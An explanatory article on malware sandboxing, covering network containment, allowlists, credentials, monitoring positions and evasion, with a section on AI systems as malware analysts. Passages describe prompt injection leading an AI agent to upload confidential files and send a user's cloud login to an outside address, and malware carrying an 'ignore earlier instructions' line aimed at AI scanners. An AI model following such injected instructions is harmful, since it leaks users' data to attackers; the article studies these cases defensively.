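Most programs need files, a network connection or a login to do their job, and nearly all have to return a result. Whatever the owner lets through the sandbox boundary for these purposes can also carry stolen data out or harmful files in, even if the boundary has no flaws.

### Four network policies

The person running a suspicious program can give it no network, a simulated internet, filtered access to the real internet, or open access.

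| Policy | What an analyst can learn | Possible harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Changes to files and settings, and the first address the program tries | None over the network |
| Simulated internet | What the program sends, and how it reacts to standard replies | None, unless the program takes over the simulator and the simulator has a real connection |
| Filtered access | Real orders and downloads from the program's controller | Anything the permitted connections can do |
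| Open access | The program's full behaviour, including attacks on real targets | Everything the program attempts |

According to Netresec's *Installing a Fake Internet with INetSim and PolarProxy*, keeping the machine offline is the safest way to stop malware from attacking others. But many samples do very little until a server responds, so the analyst may see only one failed connection. The *Advanced configuration* manual for DRAKVUF Sandbox, a malware analysis system, lists internet access as off by default, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

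A simulated internet responds to the sample's network requests. Sikorski and Honig's *Practical Malware Analysis* (2012) calls INetSim the best free tool for this. It imitates web, email, file transfer and other common services. When a password stealer looks up its author's server, INetSim can give its own address, accept the connection and record what the sample sends. According to Help Net Security's *Analyze the network behavior of unknown malware samples*, INetSim can also report a false date, which helps with malware that waits for a particular day. Simulation is often the only way to get a reaction from an old sample whose real servers have shut down.

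The simulator can't supply anything that only the real server has, such as the next order or the program that the sample would have downloaded. To get these, the sample needs real internet access. In their 2012 guidelines for malware experiments, Rossow and colleagues argue that such access makes experiments much more realistic. They add that researchers should at least redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and suppress floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline.

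Live access also makes a run harder to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti note in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that a sample's behaviour depends on outside servers that the analyst doesn't control. If its control server goes offline overnight, the sample may do nothing the next day. Behaviour can also depend on whether the machine accepts incoming connections. Rossow and colleagues mention the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in which machines that outsiders could not contact directly mostly sent spam, while machines with public addresses relayed traffic for the others.

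Cuckoo's *Per-Analysis Network Routing*, the manual for another malware analysis system, calls open internet access the "dirty line". Cuckoo lets an analyst choose a network policy for each sample, such as sending its traffic through another country or through Tor, a volunteer network that hides where traffic comes from. Both options can conceal the laboratory, but they don't limit what the sample does to its victims. The manual discourages using Tor because the volunteers who run its exit servers already have enough trouble keeping them running.

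Unrestricted network access is hard to justify for hostile code, because a filter can usually let the same commands through while blocking the attacks. Rossow and colleagues found that many research papers don't describe their precautions. Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues found a similar problem in *SoK*, which surveyed 84 papers that used malware sandboxes. They sorted the papers into three groups by purpose, and fewer than half the papers in each group discussed safety or ethics.

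### GQ and the choice for each connection

Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a laboratory that filters malware's traffic one connection at a time. They had run it for six years, at first to catch worms and later mainly to study botnets. All traffic from the infected machines passes through a gateway, which asks a separate *containment server* what to do with each new connection. The server has six possible answers:

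- **Forward** the connection unchanged.
- **Rate-limit** it, so that it carries less traffic.
- **Drop** it.
- **Redirect** it to a different destination.
- **Reflect** it to a fake service inside the laboratory.
- **Rewrite** it, changing what either side receives.

In one example of traffic rewriting, a bot requests a program from an outside server. The containment server requests a different file and replies to the bot that the program doesn't exist.

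The team developed the rules for a new sample by starting with everything forbidden:

1. Run the sample and reflect all its connections to a *sink server*, which accepts any traffic but gives no meaningful reply.
2. Study what the sample tried to send, and separate requests for orders from attacks.
3. Permit only the requests for orders, as narrowly as possible. If the bot fetches its orders from web pages whose addresses follow a pattern, permit only requests that fit the pattern, because the bot may also attack websites.
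4. Run the sample again, and repeat until it receives its orders and no attack leaves the laboratory.

One of GQ's activity reports shows how little outside access a bot may need. A Grum bot made about 146,000 connections to outside addresses. GQ forwarded 682 to the bot's controller and redirected the rest, all attempts to send email, to a fake mail server. This let the team collect the spam from over 93,000 email sessions without delivering any of it.

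Starting from a complete ban also protected outsiders from behaviour that nobody had predicted. In 2008 the team was studying the Storm botnet, including bots that relayed the controller's orders to other bots. In June these relay bots began trying to log in to other people's web servers and insert malicious code into the pages, although articles at the time often said that such bots did not attack anyone themselves. GQ had permitted only the traffic that carried orders, so the attempts ended at the sink server. A list of forbidden actions based on those articles would have let the attempts through.

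A year later, the team let Waledac's bots send one harmless test email to Gmail, because the bots stopped working unless they received the greeting that Google's mail server normally gives. Google recognised the unusual word the bots used to identify themselves and reported them, and a public blocklist then listed the laboratory's addresses as a source of spam. The team stopped allowing test emails and instead had its fake mail server fetch the greeting from the real one.

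Fake services can also fail by following a standard more strictly than the malware does. GQ's mail server at first did this with the official email standard, so some bots never got as far as sending their messages. The team noticed only because it had recorded many connections but very little spam.

GQ's method takes a lot of skilled work. An analyst can't simply reuse the rules for a known family, because labels are unreliable. One sample behaved sometimes like Grum and sometimes like another family, MegaD. The team had no tool to test whether its rules worked as intended, although the gateway capped the rate of connections regardless of the containment server's decisions. GQ also assumes that the sample can't escape its virtual machine.

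A more basic objection is that even a harmless-looking message to a controller might cause other bots to attack someone. Botlab, a similar project, stopped analysing new samples for this reason. Kreibich and colleagues reply that tight rules can always prevent harm as long as an analyst can tell orders from attacks, although the malware may then stop working. The reply is convincing for attacks that leave the laboratory directly, but it doesn't fully answer Botlab's concern, because GQ can't observe what the controller does after it receives a bot's message.

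### What an allowlist permits

Many sandboxes filter traffic with an allowlist of addresses, which is much simpler than GQ's rules. An allowlist controls which sites a program can contact but not what the program does there. A site that offers downloads may also accept uploads, publish messages or fetch pages from other sites on request. The Shai-Hulud worm posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, and many developers could not work if their allowlist excluded GitHub.

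Anthropic's Claude Cowork had this weakness at its release in January 2026. Cowork is an AI agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can contact only a short list of addresses. The list has to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's models, but the API also lets any customer upload files.

Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a leak through that address:

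1. The user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then a document from elsewhere that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. (Placing text in an agent's input so that it follows an attacker's instructions is called *prompt injection*.)
2. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded one of the confidential files with the attacker's key.
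3. The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, found the address on the allowlist and let the upload through.
4. The file arrived in the attacker's account.

The user did not have to approve any of these steps. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting such instructions. According to PromptArmor, another researcher had already reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

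Nothing escaped from the virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the hypervisor and other widely used components worked, but a proxy the company's own engineers had written failed. The company concludes that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because every function a program can reach at a permitted address becomes part of the attack surface.

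Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request uses. Each virtual machine receives its own token when a session starts, and a new proxy passes a request to the API only if it carries that token. The proxy rejects the attacker's key even though the address is correct. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check had to happen on the user's computer because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer.

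Because the new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, a program that took control of the guest's kernel might be able to disable it. The program would not be able to reach a proxy on the host. The repair also covers only one address. Whoever maintains an allowlist has to work out which accounts and actions the job requires at each address, and block the rest. For example, a job might need to download from a package site but not upload to it. To distinguish the two in encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it. The proxy can then read everything the program sends, so it must be well protected.

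### Credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves who is making a request. Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. If a program inside can read one, it can send a copy to an attacker, who can use it long after the owner has deleted the sandbox.

In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a list of routine-looking tasks that included sending the colleague's cloud login to an outside address. Claude sent the login in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic explains that the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Either keeping the login out of the agent's reach or blocking the outside address would have prevented the theft.

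Many programs need to use a credential but not to know it. Suppose the firm with the old records wants its conversion program to read a product list from a company database. A proxy outside the guest can make the request on the program's behalf:

1. The program asks the proxy for the product list without giving a password.
2. The proxy checks that this guest may read that list.
3. The proxy adds the password and forwards the request to the database.
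4. The proxy returns the list to the program, but not the password.

A proxy that adds the database password to a program's requests hides the password from the program but doesn't by itself protect the database. If the proxy forwards every request, the program can delete the whole database without seeing the password. The proxy therefore needs an allowlist of actions and must attach the password only to requests for that database.

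Some programs can't work through a proxy and have to hold a credential themselves. That credential should be separate from the user's own, limited to the job and short-lived. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions, which the user can cancel without affecting any other login. A separate token also makes it possible to tell from the logs which requests came from the sandbox.

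Giving a token a short lifetime, such as an hour, stops attackers from saving it for a later campaign, but does little against a program that uses it immediately. At 100 megabits per second, such a program can copy a gigabyte in 80 seconds. When the data is valuable, the token's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime.

### Shared folders

A program can work directly on the owner's files in a shared folder, but it can also damage them. Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option helps against careless deletion, but a program that can write to a file can still ruin its contents. For the renaming script, it is safer to copy the photographs into the sandbox, run the script and compare the results with the originals before replacing anything.

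The software that shares the folder also has to handle links correctly. A link inside the folder can point to a file elsewhere on the host. If the software checks where the link is stored before following it, but not where it leads, the program may reach a file the owner never meant to share. Anthropic advises following the link first and then checking where it leads.

A program that can write to a shared folder can also leave something there that the host later runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let a project folder run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command it found there. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed. Other programs may lack this protection, so an owner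 should not open a folder from a sandbox in a programming tool on the host, even to inspect it.

### Package mirrors and caches

Programs often download other software while they run. To avoid giving each sandbox internet access, an organisation can set up a *package mirror*, a local server with copies of packages from a public registry. A cache keeps files that one run has downloaded or built so that the next run can use them. Both save time, but each is a service outside the sandbox that a hostile program can contact.

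The package mirror often has internet access that the sandboxes lack, so a program that exploits a flaw to take over the mirror gains that access. A package service played a part in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The mirror should therefore run in its own sandbox, with no credentials for other systems and permission to contact only the registry.

Requests can also carry data out. Many mirrors forward requests for packages they don't have to the public registry, so a program could leak a stolen password by putting it in a package name. The owner can prevent this by filling the mirror beforehand with approved packages and refusing all other requests, though developers then have to wait for someone to add a new package.

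A shared cache that programs can write to creates a path from one sandbox to another. If a hostile program replaces a package in the cache, every later run that uses it will execute the attacker's version. Programs from unknown authors should have their own cache or read-only access to the shared one. The owner should also limit how much each sandbox can store and request, so one program can't fill the disk and stop everyone else's work.

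Giving each group of sandboxes its own services avoids most of these problems. GQ's experiments generally ran this way. Kreibich and colleagues could have shared services between experiments but never found it necessary. Separate services for every job would cost a large company more, so it might reserve them for programs it considers hostile.

### Disposal

After each run, the owner should assume that the program has changed everything it could write to. The owner can then restore a *snapshot*, which is a copy of the virtual machine's disk, and often its memory, saved before the program arrived. This is quicker than trying to find and undo the changes.

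GQ could automatically return a machine to its clean state and infect it again, for example when a bot had sent no email for 30 minutes. For malware that refuses to run in a virtual machine, the team used small physical computers and reinstalled their disks over the network, which took about six minutes. Restoring the system from a hidden part of the same disk took about ten minutes but worked on all the computers at once. The network method is safer because malware with full control of a computer might alter the hidden copy.

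Restoring a snapshot resets only the virtual machine. It does not undo changes the program made to shared folders or package caches outside it, or recover data that has already been sent out. If the program escaped to the host, the host may no longer be trustworthy, and its owner should reinstall it from a source the program could not have reached.

Snapshots also go out of date. A snapshot from January lacks every security fix released since then, and it may contain a token that someone forgot to remove. The owner should regularly rebuild the virtual machine from current software and take a new snapshot before running anything untrusted in it.

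### Results

The owner usually wants to keep something from the run, if only a report. Every file from the sandbox is as untrusted as the program that made it. A document can contain code that runs when someone opens it, and a web page that displays a report can execute a script hidden in one of the sample's file names. Plain text and simple tables are safer than formats that can contain code. The owner can convert a more complex file, such as a pickle file, in a second disposable sandbox.

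A report can also affect an AI agent that reads it. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the successful instructions in an internal Slack channel. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow the instructions. The staff added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

A file in a safe format can still contain wrong data. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 converted records and compares a random 300 with the originals. If the program altered 1% of the records, the firm has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the program altered a single record, such as the bank account of a large supplier, the chance is only 3%, so the firm should check every record of that kind.

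### Claims of zero leakage

The results can also hide data. A program could store one bit in each of the 10,000 records by adding or omitting a space at the end, which nobody would notice. Those bits could hold 39 encryption keys of 256 bits each. If the firm later sent the file to the program's author to ask for help, the author could read the keys. The firm can remove extra spaces, but the program might use the order of the records or the rounding of a number instead.

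This is a covert channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could find them all. Even a run that reports only "succeeded" or "failed" can reveal one bit to whoever learns the outcome, so 256 runs could reveal a 256-bit key. A claim that a sandbox leaks nothing is therefore believable only if the program has no secrets or if nothing about the run reaches anyone outside. Otherwise, the owner can say which channels are closed and how much data the others could carry.

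Removing the secrets is often easier than closing the channels that could leak them. The firm could replace its customers' names and addresses with random codes before the conversion and restore them afterwards, so the program never receives them.

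## How a malware sample is run and observed

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email with the attachment Invoice_4471.zip. The archive contains a file with a PDF icon. The clerk wasn't expecting an invoice and forwards the email to the company's malware analyst, who has to find out whether the file is malicious, what it does and whether it has reached other computers.

### Before the run

The analyst saves the file without opening it and computes its hash so that readers of the final report can check that they have the same file.

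The analyst then searches public scanning services for the hash. A search reveals only the hash, but uploading the file may expose internal company information in it. Many companies run their own sandbox for this reason, according to Packt's *Installing and using Cuckoo Sandbox*. After an upload, an attacker who wrote the file for one company could also search for its hash and learn that somebody had found it.

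This search finds nothing, but the sample could still be a variant of known malware, because an attacker can change a file's hash by changing one byte. According to *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012), antivirus companies at the time often received thousands of new samples a day and had to separate new threats from variants of old ones. A *fuzzy hash* can help, because similar files have similar fuzzy hashes, but the analyst finds no close match this way either.

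The next step is static analysis. The file's first bytes show that it is a Windows program, so the PDF icon is a disguise. A program of this size normally contains hundreds of readable phrases and a long list of the Windows functions it uses. This one has almost no readable text, lists five functions, and contains mostly random-looking data, so it is probably packed.

### Packed and obfuscated programs

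A *packer* compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short piece of code that restores it. Static analysis of the packed file reveals only that code and a block of scrambled data. The analyst can use standard tools to reverse the packing done by some well-known packers, but malware authors also write their own. Legitimate companies also pack their software to save space or discourage copying, so packing doesn't prove bad intent.

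*Obfuscation* leaves the code in place but makes it hard to follow. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested how far this can go by replacing fixed numbers in a program, such as the location of the next function, with calculations that always produce those numbers. One version of the calculation has 32 steps, each taking one of two branches depending on a random number. The possible results an analysis tool has to consider can double at every step, reaching about 4.3 billion, unless the tool is designed to recognize the trick or uses an approximation. A second version hides the number behind a type of logic puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

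The researchers applied the method to three worms that four commercial scanners had recognised. Two of the scanners then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. A more advanced research detector, which looked for programs copying their own file to another place, also missed all three because it could no longer tell which functions the worms called. In tests on ordinary programs, the simpler version of the disguise made the code a little over three times as large on average, and programs that calculate heavily took about 50% longer to run.

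Although the experiment used only three worms and scanners have changed a great deal since 2007, its principle still holds. Obfuscation can hide a number from someone reading the code, but the processor has to calculate that number to run the program. Mileto (2024) points out that packed code must likewise be restored to its original form in memory before it can run. Running a sample therefore gives the analyst a chance to copy the unpacked program and record what it does.

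Moser and colleagues concluded that dynamic analysis is a necessary complement to static analysis. It doesn't replace static analysis, because a run shows only what the program did on that occasion, and some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox. Once the analyst has the unpacked code, static analysis can examine the parts that didn't run.

### The run

The analyst first writes down what to learn from the run: how the program survives a restart, what data it takes and which servers it contacts. These questions determine which kind of sandbox to use. *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026), an industry body's checklist for testing security products, distinguishes sandboxes that filter incoming email from those used for full investigations. A filter has to respond almost at once and records little, while an investigation can take much longer and record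 far more. An analyst with one file and these three questions chooses an investigation sandbox.

The sandbox is a virtual machine on a dedicated host, connected only to a simulated internet. It has the same versions of Windows and office software as the clerk's computer, some fake invoices and a browser with invented saved passwords. The analyst first runs a harmless program in it to learn what Windows does by itself, such as checking for updates, and doesn't later blame the sample for this. The analyst then restores the machine, takes a snapshot and starts the sample. The log (also invented) reads:

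- **0 seconds.** The program displays a message that the PDF is damaged.
- **3 seconds.** It unpacks itself in memory and starts a second process.
- **5 seconds.** It copies itself into the user's folder under the name of a common update tool.
- **6 seconds.** It adds an entry to the registry, the Windows database of settings, so that the copy starts at every login.
- **9 seconds.** It opens passwords.db, where the browser keeps the invented passwords.
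- **14 seconds.** It looks up a server's address, gets a reply from the simulated internet and sends two kilobytes of encrypted data.
- **120 seconds.** The analyst pauses the machine.

The malware that Alrawi and colleagues examined generally followed the same order. A sample set itself to run again after a restart, then did its work, then contacted its server. If the log had ended after six seconds, the analyst would have suspected that the sample had crashed or stopped on purpose.

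The analyst copies the log, the network traffic, the new files and an image of the machine's memory to a separate place before restoring the snapshot. A second run from the same snapshot may reveal more, for example if the date is different or the user logs out and in again.

### Where the monitor sits

The analyst can record the run from four positions.

| Position | What the analyst sees | Cost | Visibility to the sample |
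|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sample's own process | Each monitored function call, with its details | Low | High |
| In the guest's kernel | Requests from every program in the guest | A driver that has to keep up with changes to Windows | Low, unless the sample takes over the kernel |
| In the hypervisor | The guest's memory and processor, including its kernel | Hard to build, and each recorded event pauses the guest | Low, but the sample may detect the virtual machine or the delays |
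| Afterwards, from memory and disk | What the sample left behind | Storage, and skilled work after the run | None during the run |

*Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox* (Willems, Holz and Freiling, 2007) describes a system designed to analyse Windows malware automatically. CWSandbox works from the first position, as does Cuckoo, a free system that began as a student project in 2010, according to Packt's *Cuckoo Malware Analysis*. In *Haow do I sandbox?!?!*, Bremer (2013) describes how Cuckoo runs a sample. It creates the sample's process but holds it before its first instruction, loads a monitor into it, and then lets it run. The monitor places *hooks* on Windows functions, so that each call goes first to the monitor, which records it and passes it on. When the invoice program opens passwords.db, the log contains the function's name, the file's path and the result.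 The log is easy to read, but the monitor is in memory that the sample controls, so the sample can find it or avoid the functions it watches.

A monitor in the guest's kernel is harder to avoid because every program has to ask the kernel to open a file. Van Dijk's *Stealthy and in depth behavioural malware analysis with Zandbak* presents a monitor that runs entirely in the kernel, where ordinary malware lacks the privileges to detect it. The log still shows the request for passwords.db, but not every call the program made to Windows libraries beforehand.

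DRAKVUF, on which DRAKVUF Sandbox is based, watches from the Xen hypervisor. It sets traps at chosen points in the guest's kernel. When the request for passwords.db reaches one, the processor pauses the guest and DRAKVUF reads the guest's memory. To recognise the file name among the raw bytes, it needs a map of how that version of Windows arranges its data. *Scalability, Fidelity and Stealth in the DRAKVUF Dynamic Malware Analysis System* also describes tracing the kernel's internal functions, which can expose malware hiding in the kernel. DRAKVUF can start a sample without any helper program in the guest. It can also recover a deleted file from memory before Windows discards it, which matters because many files that malware creates never reach the disk. These descriptions come from DRAKVUF's developers. Malware may still detect the virtual machine even when the monitor is hidden.

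Kruegel (2014) explains in *Full System Emulation* that all three kinds of monitor can miss what happens between calls. The log for the invoice program shows that it read a password file and later sent two kilobytes of encrypted data, but not whether that data contained the passwords. A sandbox that imitates the whole processor in software can follow the data from one instruction to the next, but runs much more slowly. The analyst can avoid that slowdown here by searching the sample's memory for the saved passwords, which are invented and appear nowhere else. Finding one next to the prepared message is strong evidence of theft.

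Analysts can also collect evidence from the memory and disk of a physical computer. *LO-PHI: Low-Observable Physical Host Instrumentation for Malware Analysis* describes hardware that reads a running computer's memory and the traffic to its disk, and software that uses the traffic to work out which files changed. The researchers ran thousands of samples this way. An analyst who only compares the disk before and after a run can easily miss a file that the sample created and deleted in between.

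Tools also differ in what they extract from a sample. CAPE, which other developers developed from the first version of Cuckoo, adds automatic unpacking. According to its documentation, it can also extract a sample's *configuration*, the settings its author put in it. For the invoice program, these might include four server addresses, although the program contacted only one during the run. An earlier method was to save a process's whole memory and search it. CAPE's developers expected malware authors to defeat that sooner or later, so they built a debugger, a tool that can stop the program at a chosen instruction and copy the data present at that point.

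Miller and colleagues compare such products by scoring their features on a checklist and weighting the scores. But their formula rescales the totals so that the lowest-scoring product in a comparison gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Products with totals of 80, 82 and 84 would get 0, 50 and 100. A buyer should look at the original totals, and should know that most of the checklist's contributors work for companies that sell sandboxes.

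### How much the settings matter

Alrawi and colleagues studied how researchers configure malware sandboxes and how much difference the configuration makes. They collected over 350 papers from two decades and selected 84 for close study, favouring relevant, widely cited papers from prominent venues.

Fewer than 40% of the 84 papers documented settings such as the installed software and the length of the run. Many ran each sample for between two and six minutes without giving a reason. Almost none used physical machines. Monitoring from outside the guest during the run was the most common approach, and examining memory or disk afterwards was the least common. From these practices the review derives seven guidelines, and it adds an eighth on safety and ethics:

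1. Configure each part of the sandbox separately, and prefer evidence collected outside the guest after the run, which keeps the set-up simple.
2. Use virtual or emulated machines for most work, because physical ones are harder to deploy.
3. Disguise any monitoring tools inside the guest, and record network traffic from outside it.
4. Make the machine look used, with installed programs, documents and mouse movements.
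5. Test the sandbox with malware whose behaviour is already known.
6. Compare evidence from at least two monitoring components.
7. Start with a run of two minutes, try other lengths too, and stop early if the sample crashes.

The team then tested the guidelines on 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families. The "guided" sandbox was VMRay, a commercial product that monitors from the hypervisor. The team added 18 programs, 280 fake documents and a script that clicked the mouse. The "unguided" sandbox was Cuckoo with its default settings. For each family, the team had listed traces that a working sample should leave, and it counted how many samples left at least one.

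On average, the guided sandbox showed file traces in 1.6 times as many samples as the unguided one, malicious network traffic in 4.5 times as many, registry traces in 4.6 times as many and process traces in 11.3 times as many. For Agent Tesla, a password stealer, 47.5% of samples produced malicious network traffic in the guided sandbox and none did in the unguided one.

The researchers also trained a program to identify a sample's family from its traces. The best version was right 96.5% of the time with data from the guided sandbox and 70.3% with data from the unguided one. The review reports this difference as an improvement of roughly 25%, and it means the program made about one-eighth as many errors with the guided data. The 70.3% is probably somewhat inflated, because the program could recognise certain families by the absence of any traces. Combining both sandboxes' data raised accuracy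 only to 97.4%.

The comparison doesn't show which guideline helped. The two sandboxes differed in manufacturer, monitoring position and settings, so the fake documents may have made a large difference or none. To find out, someone would have to run the same product with and without them. The comparison also doesn't show that VMRay is better than a carefully configured Cuckoo.

The ratios are based on the number of samples that left an expected trace, so 11.3 doesn't mean that the analyst sees 11.3 times as much behaviour. That ratio is so high partly because the unguided sandbox showed process traces in only two families. All the samples were malware from known families, so the results don't show how well either sandbox would separate malicious files from harmless ones or handle a new family.

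Even the guided sandbox often failed. Only 26.5% of samples from the Formbook family produced malicious network traffic, mostly because the others detected the analysis. In the BlackNET family, 72% of samples crashed, some because software they needed was missing. An analyst who sees nothing happen should run a known sample in the same sandbox before concluding that the new one is harmless.

### From evidence to detection rules

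The company now wants to find the invoice program on other computers and block it in future. A rule that matches its hash gives almost no false alarms, but it misses every variant. Broader rules use different parts of the evidence:

- **File contents.** YARA, a widely used tool, searches files or memory for patterns, such as two unusual phrases from the unpacked program.
- **Network traffic.** A tool such as Suricata can look for the form of the message that the program sends to its server.
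- **Behaviour.** A rule can combine several actions, for example a program that copies itself into the user's folder, adds itself to the registry's login entries and then opens the password file.

The analyst searches memory for a pattern taken from the unpacked program, because that pattern won't match the packed file on disk. A pattern from the packed file is easier to apply, but it fails as soon as the attacker packs the program differently.

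The analyst tests each rule on clean files before using it. A rule that wrongly matches one file in 10,000 gives 200 false alarms across two million files. The analyst must check server addresses too, because malware also contacts ordinary websites. Alrawi and colleagues recorded 6,610 domains and addresses in their tests and discarded about a fifth as harmless. They didn't automatically discard every well-known site, because some malware gets its commands from one.

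The final report should separate the analyst's observations from their conclusions. For example, the analyst observed that the program opened passwords.db after nine seconds, and the fake password in the message it prepared supports the conclusion that it steals passwords. The report also gives the Windows version, the network policy and the length of the run. It should say that the program didn't try to spread within two minutes, not that it can't spread.

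### AI systems as malware analysts

AI systems can now do parts of this work. A language model can explain what a program does from the sandbox's log or from code recovered from the program. An AI agent can also choose its own tools, such as a *decompiler*, which turns machine code into code closer to what the programmer wrote.

In August 2025 Microsoft published two tests of such an agent, Project Ire. The first used a public collection of malicious and legitimate Windows drivers. The agent identified 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged about 2% of the legitimate ones. The second used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. The agent identified 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious.

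The 89% figure depends on the share of files that were malicious, which must have been a little over half, given Microsoft's numbers. If an agent with the same error rates checked 10,000 email attachments, of which 100 were malicious, it would catch 26 of them and raise 396 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be right. The real result should be better, because ordinary attachments are easier to judge than files that had already defeated other systems. Still, a company should test an AI analyst on its own files before relying on it.

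Quesma, a software company, tested a related skill in February 2026 by adding *backdoors*, which allow secret access, to compiled programs and asking AI agents to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time, and most models often reported backdoors in clean programs. More capable models have appeared since, so that rate is probably out of date. The false alarms may be the more lasting problem, because a model asked to find something suspicious can nearly always produce a plausible explanation. Miller and colleagues added a criterion for AI to their checklist in 2026, but it covers sandboxes that test an AI model as the sample, not how well a model analyzes samples.

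Malware authors have also begun to include text aimed at AI analysts. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described an apparently unfinished Windows sample that contained a written instruction to ignore earlier instructions and report that no malware was present. Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the instruction failed on both. In December 2025 another company, Koi Security, reported a malicious npm package containing a sentence that said the code was legitimate. The sentence had no function in the program, so it was probably meant to influence an AI scanner.

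These are forms of prompt injection, and two failures against two models don't show that the method will keep failing. But developers of harmless programs have little reason to tell an analyst what to conclude, so the company can treat such text as a warning sign and look for it with an ordinary search.

An AI system is most useful where someone can easily check its work. For example, an analyst can check a finding that the invoice program reads passwords.db by looking for that event in the log. No single event can confirm that the program is harmless, so the AI system's verdict alone should not be enough to release a suspicious file. The system also shouldn't hold company passwords or be able to change the detection rules by itself, because every sample it reads may contain instructions from an attacker.

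## What a sandboxed run can fail to reveal

If the invoice program had displayed its message about a damaged PDF and then closed, the log would have shown no harmful behavior. The analyst still couldn't have called the program safe. A run shows only what a program did once, for a limited time, on one computer, and much of its code may never have executed.

The Michelangelo virus, for example, did its damage only on 6 March, the artist's birthday (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007, *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*). An analyst who ran it on a random day had a 1 in 365 chance of seeing that damage, and running it on 100 random days would have raised the chance only to about 24%. An analyst who suspected a date trigger could set the sandbox's clock to each day of the year in turn, which takes about 12 hours at two minutes per run. But if the program also needed a particular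 file, all 365 runs could still show no damage.

### Why harmful programs stay quiet

Many malware writers try to hide their programs' behaviour from analysts who use sandboxes. A program may close if it detects signs of analysis, or wait longer than a sandbox is likely to run. It may do nothing until a person uses the computer or until it finds a particular target. It may also need instructions from a remote server, which may be offline or reply only to certain computers.

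A program may do little in a sandbox without having recognised that it is in one. Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, tries to insert its code into other programs, and its targets vary from sample to sample. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Every Second Count?* that Blackmoon samples soon closed in their sandbox because none of the targeted programs was running. The samples would have done the same on many real computers.

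Nobody has a reliable figure for how much malware evades analysis. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) lists earlier estimates that contradict one another. In 2008, one team found that 4% of its samples hid their behaviour in a virtual machine and 39% did so under a debugger. A year later, another team found techniques aimed at Anubis, a public sandbox, in only 0.03% of about 900,000 samples. A later study reported that 25.56% of its samples tried to evade Anubis. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2014 count by the security company Symantec, in which 18% of samples would not run in a virtual machine.

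These studies counted different things in different collections of malware, and all four figures are more than ten years old. The larger experiments on remedies are also dated; one used Windows XP and samples from 2013, and another used Windows 7 and samples from 2019 and 2020. Their percentages are at best a rough guide to malware in 2026.

### Longer runs

If a program waits before acting, an analyst can run it for longer. Küchler and colleagues tested how much this helps. They collected about 86,000 malicious Windows programs, each on the day it first reached the scanning service VirusTotal, and about 14,000 harmless ones. They ran each program in an emulator for up to 15 minutes and recorded which parts of its code ran.

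More than half of the malicious samples that ran properly ended within a minute, and 81% ended within ten. In the first two minutes, the samples executed 98% of the code they executed in 15 minutes. The last five minutes added 0.2%. Samples that kept running mostly repeated themselves, for example by infecting one file after another. The team also trained a program to separate malicious samples from harmless ones. It scored 0.968 with data from the first minute and 0.966 with data from the first ten, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

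The 98% is a share of the code that ran, which averaged only about 22% of a sample's code. The harmless programs executed about 24% of theirs, so unused code isn't suspicious in itself. The team had also removed samples that did very little, including nearly 10% of the malicious ones, because many had probably failed to start or detected the emulator. A program that waits an hour before acting would have added nothing to the total. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two minutes is enough for malware that acts in a sandbox, but it can't show how much malware stays inactive there.

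A two-minute run can also miss most of the outside addresses a sample contacts. In a 2011 experiment that Küchler and colleagues cite, Rossow's team ran samples for up to an hour and found that only 23.6% of the addresses they contacted appeared in the first five minutes. An analyst who wants a list of servers to block should therefore run the sample for much longer than one who only wants to know whether it is malicious.

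A machine that works around the clock can complete 720 two-minute runs a day but only 96 fifteen-minute runs, not counting the time to reset it. Skipping the program's pauses and moving the sandbox's clock forward to match takes less machine time than longer runs. Of the malicious samples, 3.1% paused for more than three minutes in total and 2.3% for more than ten, so a short run that didn't skip the pauses would miss most of what those samples do.

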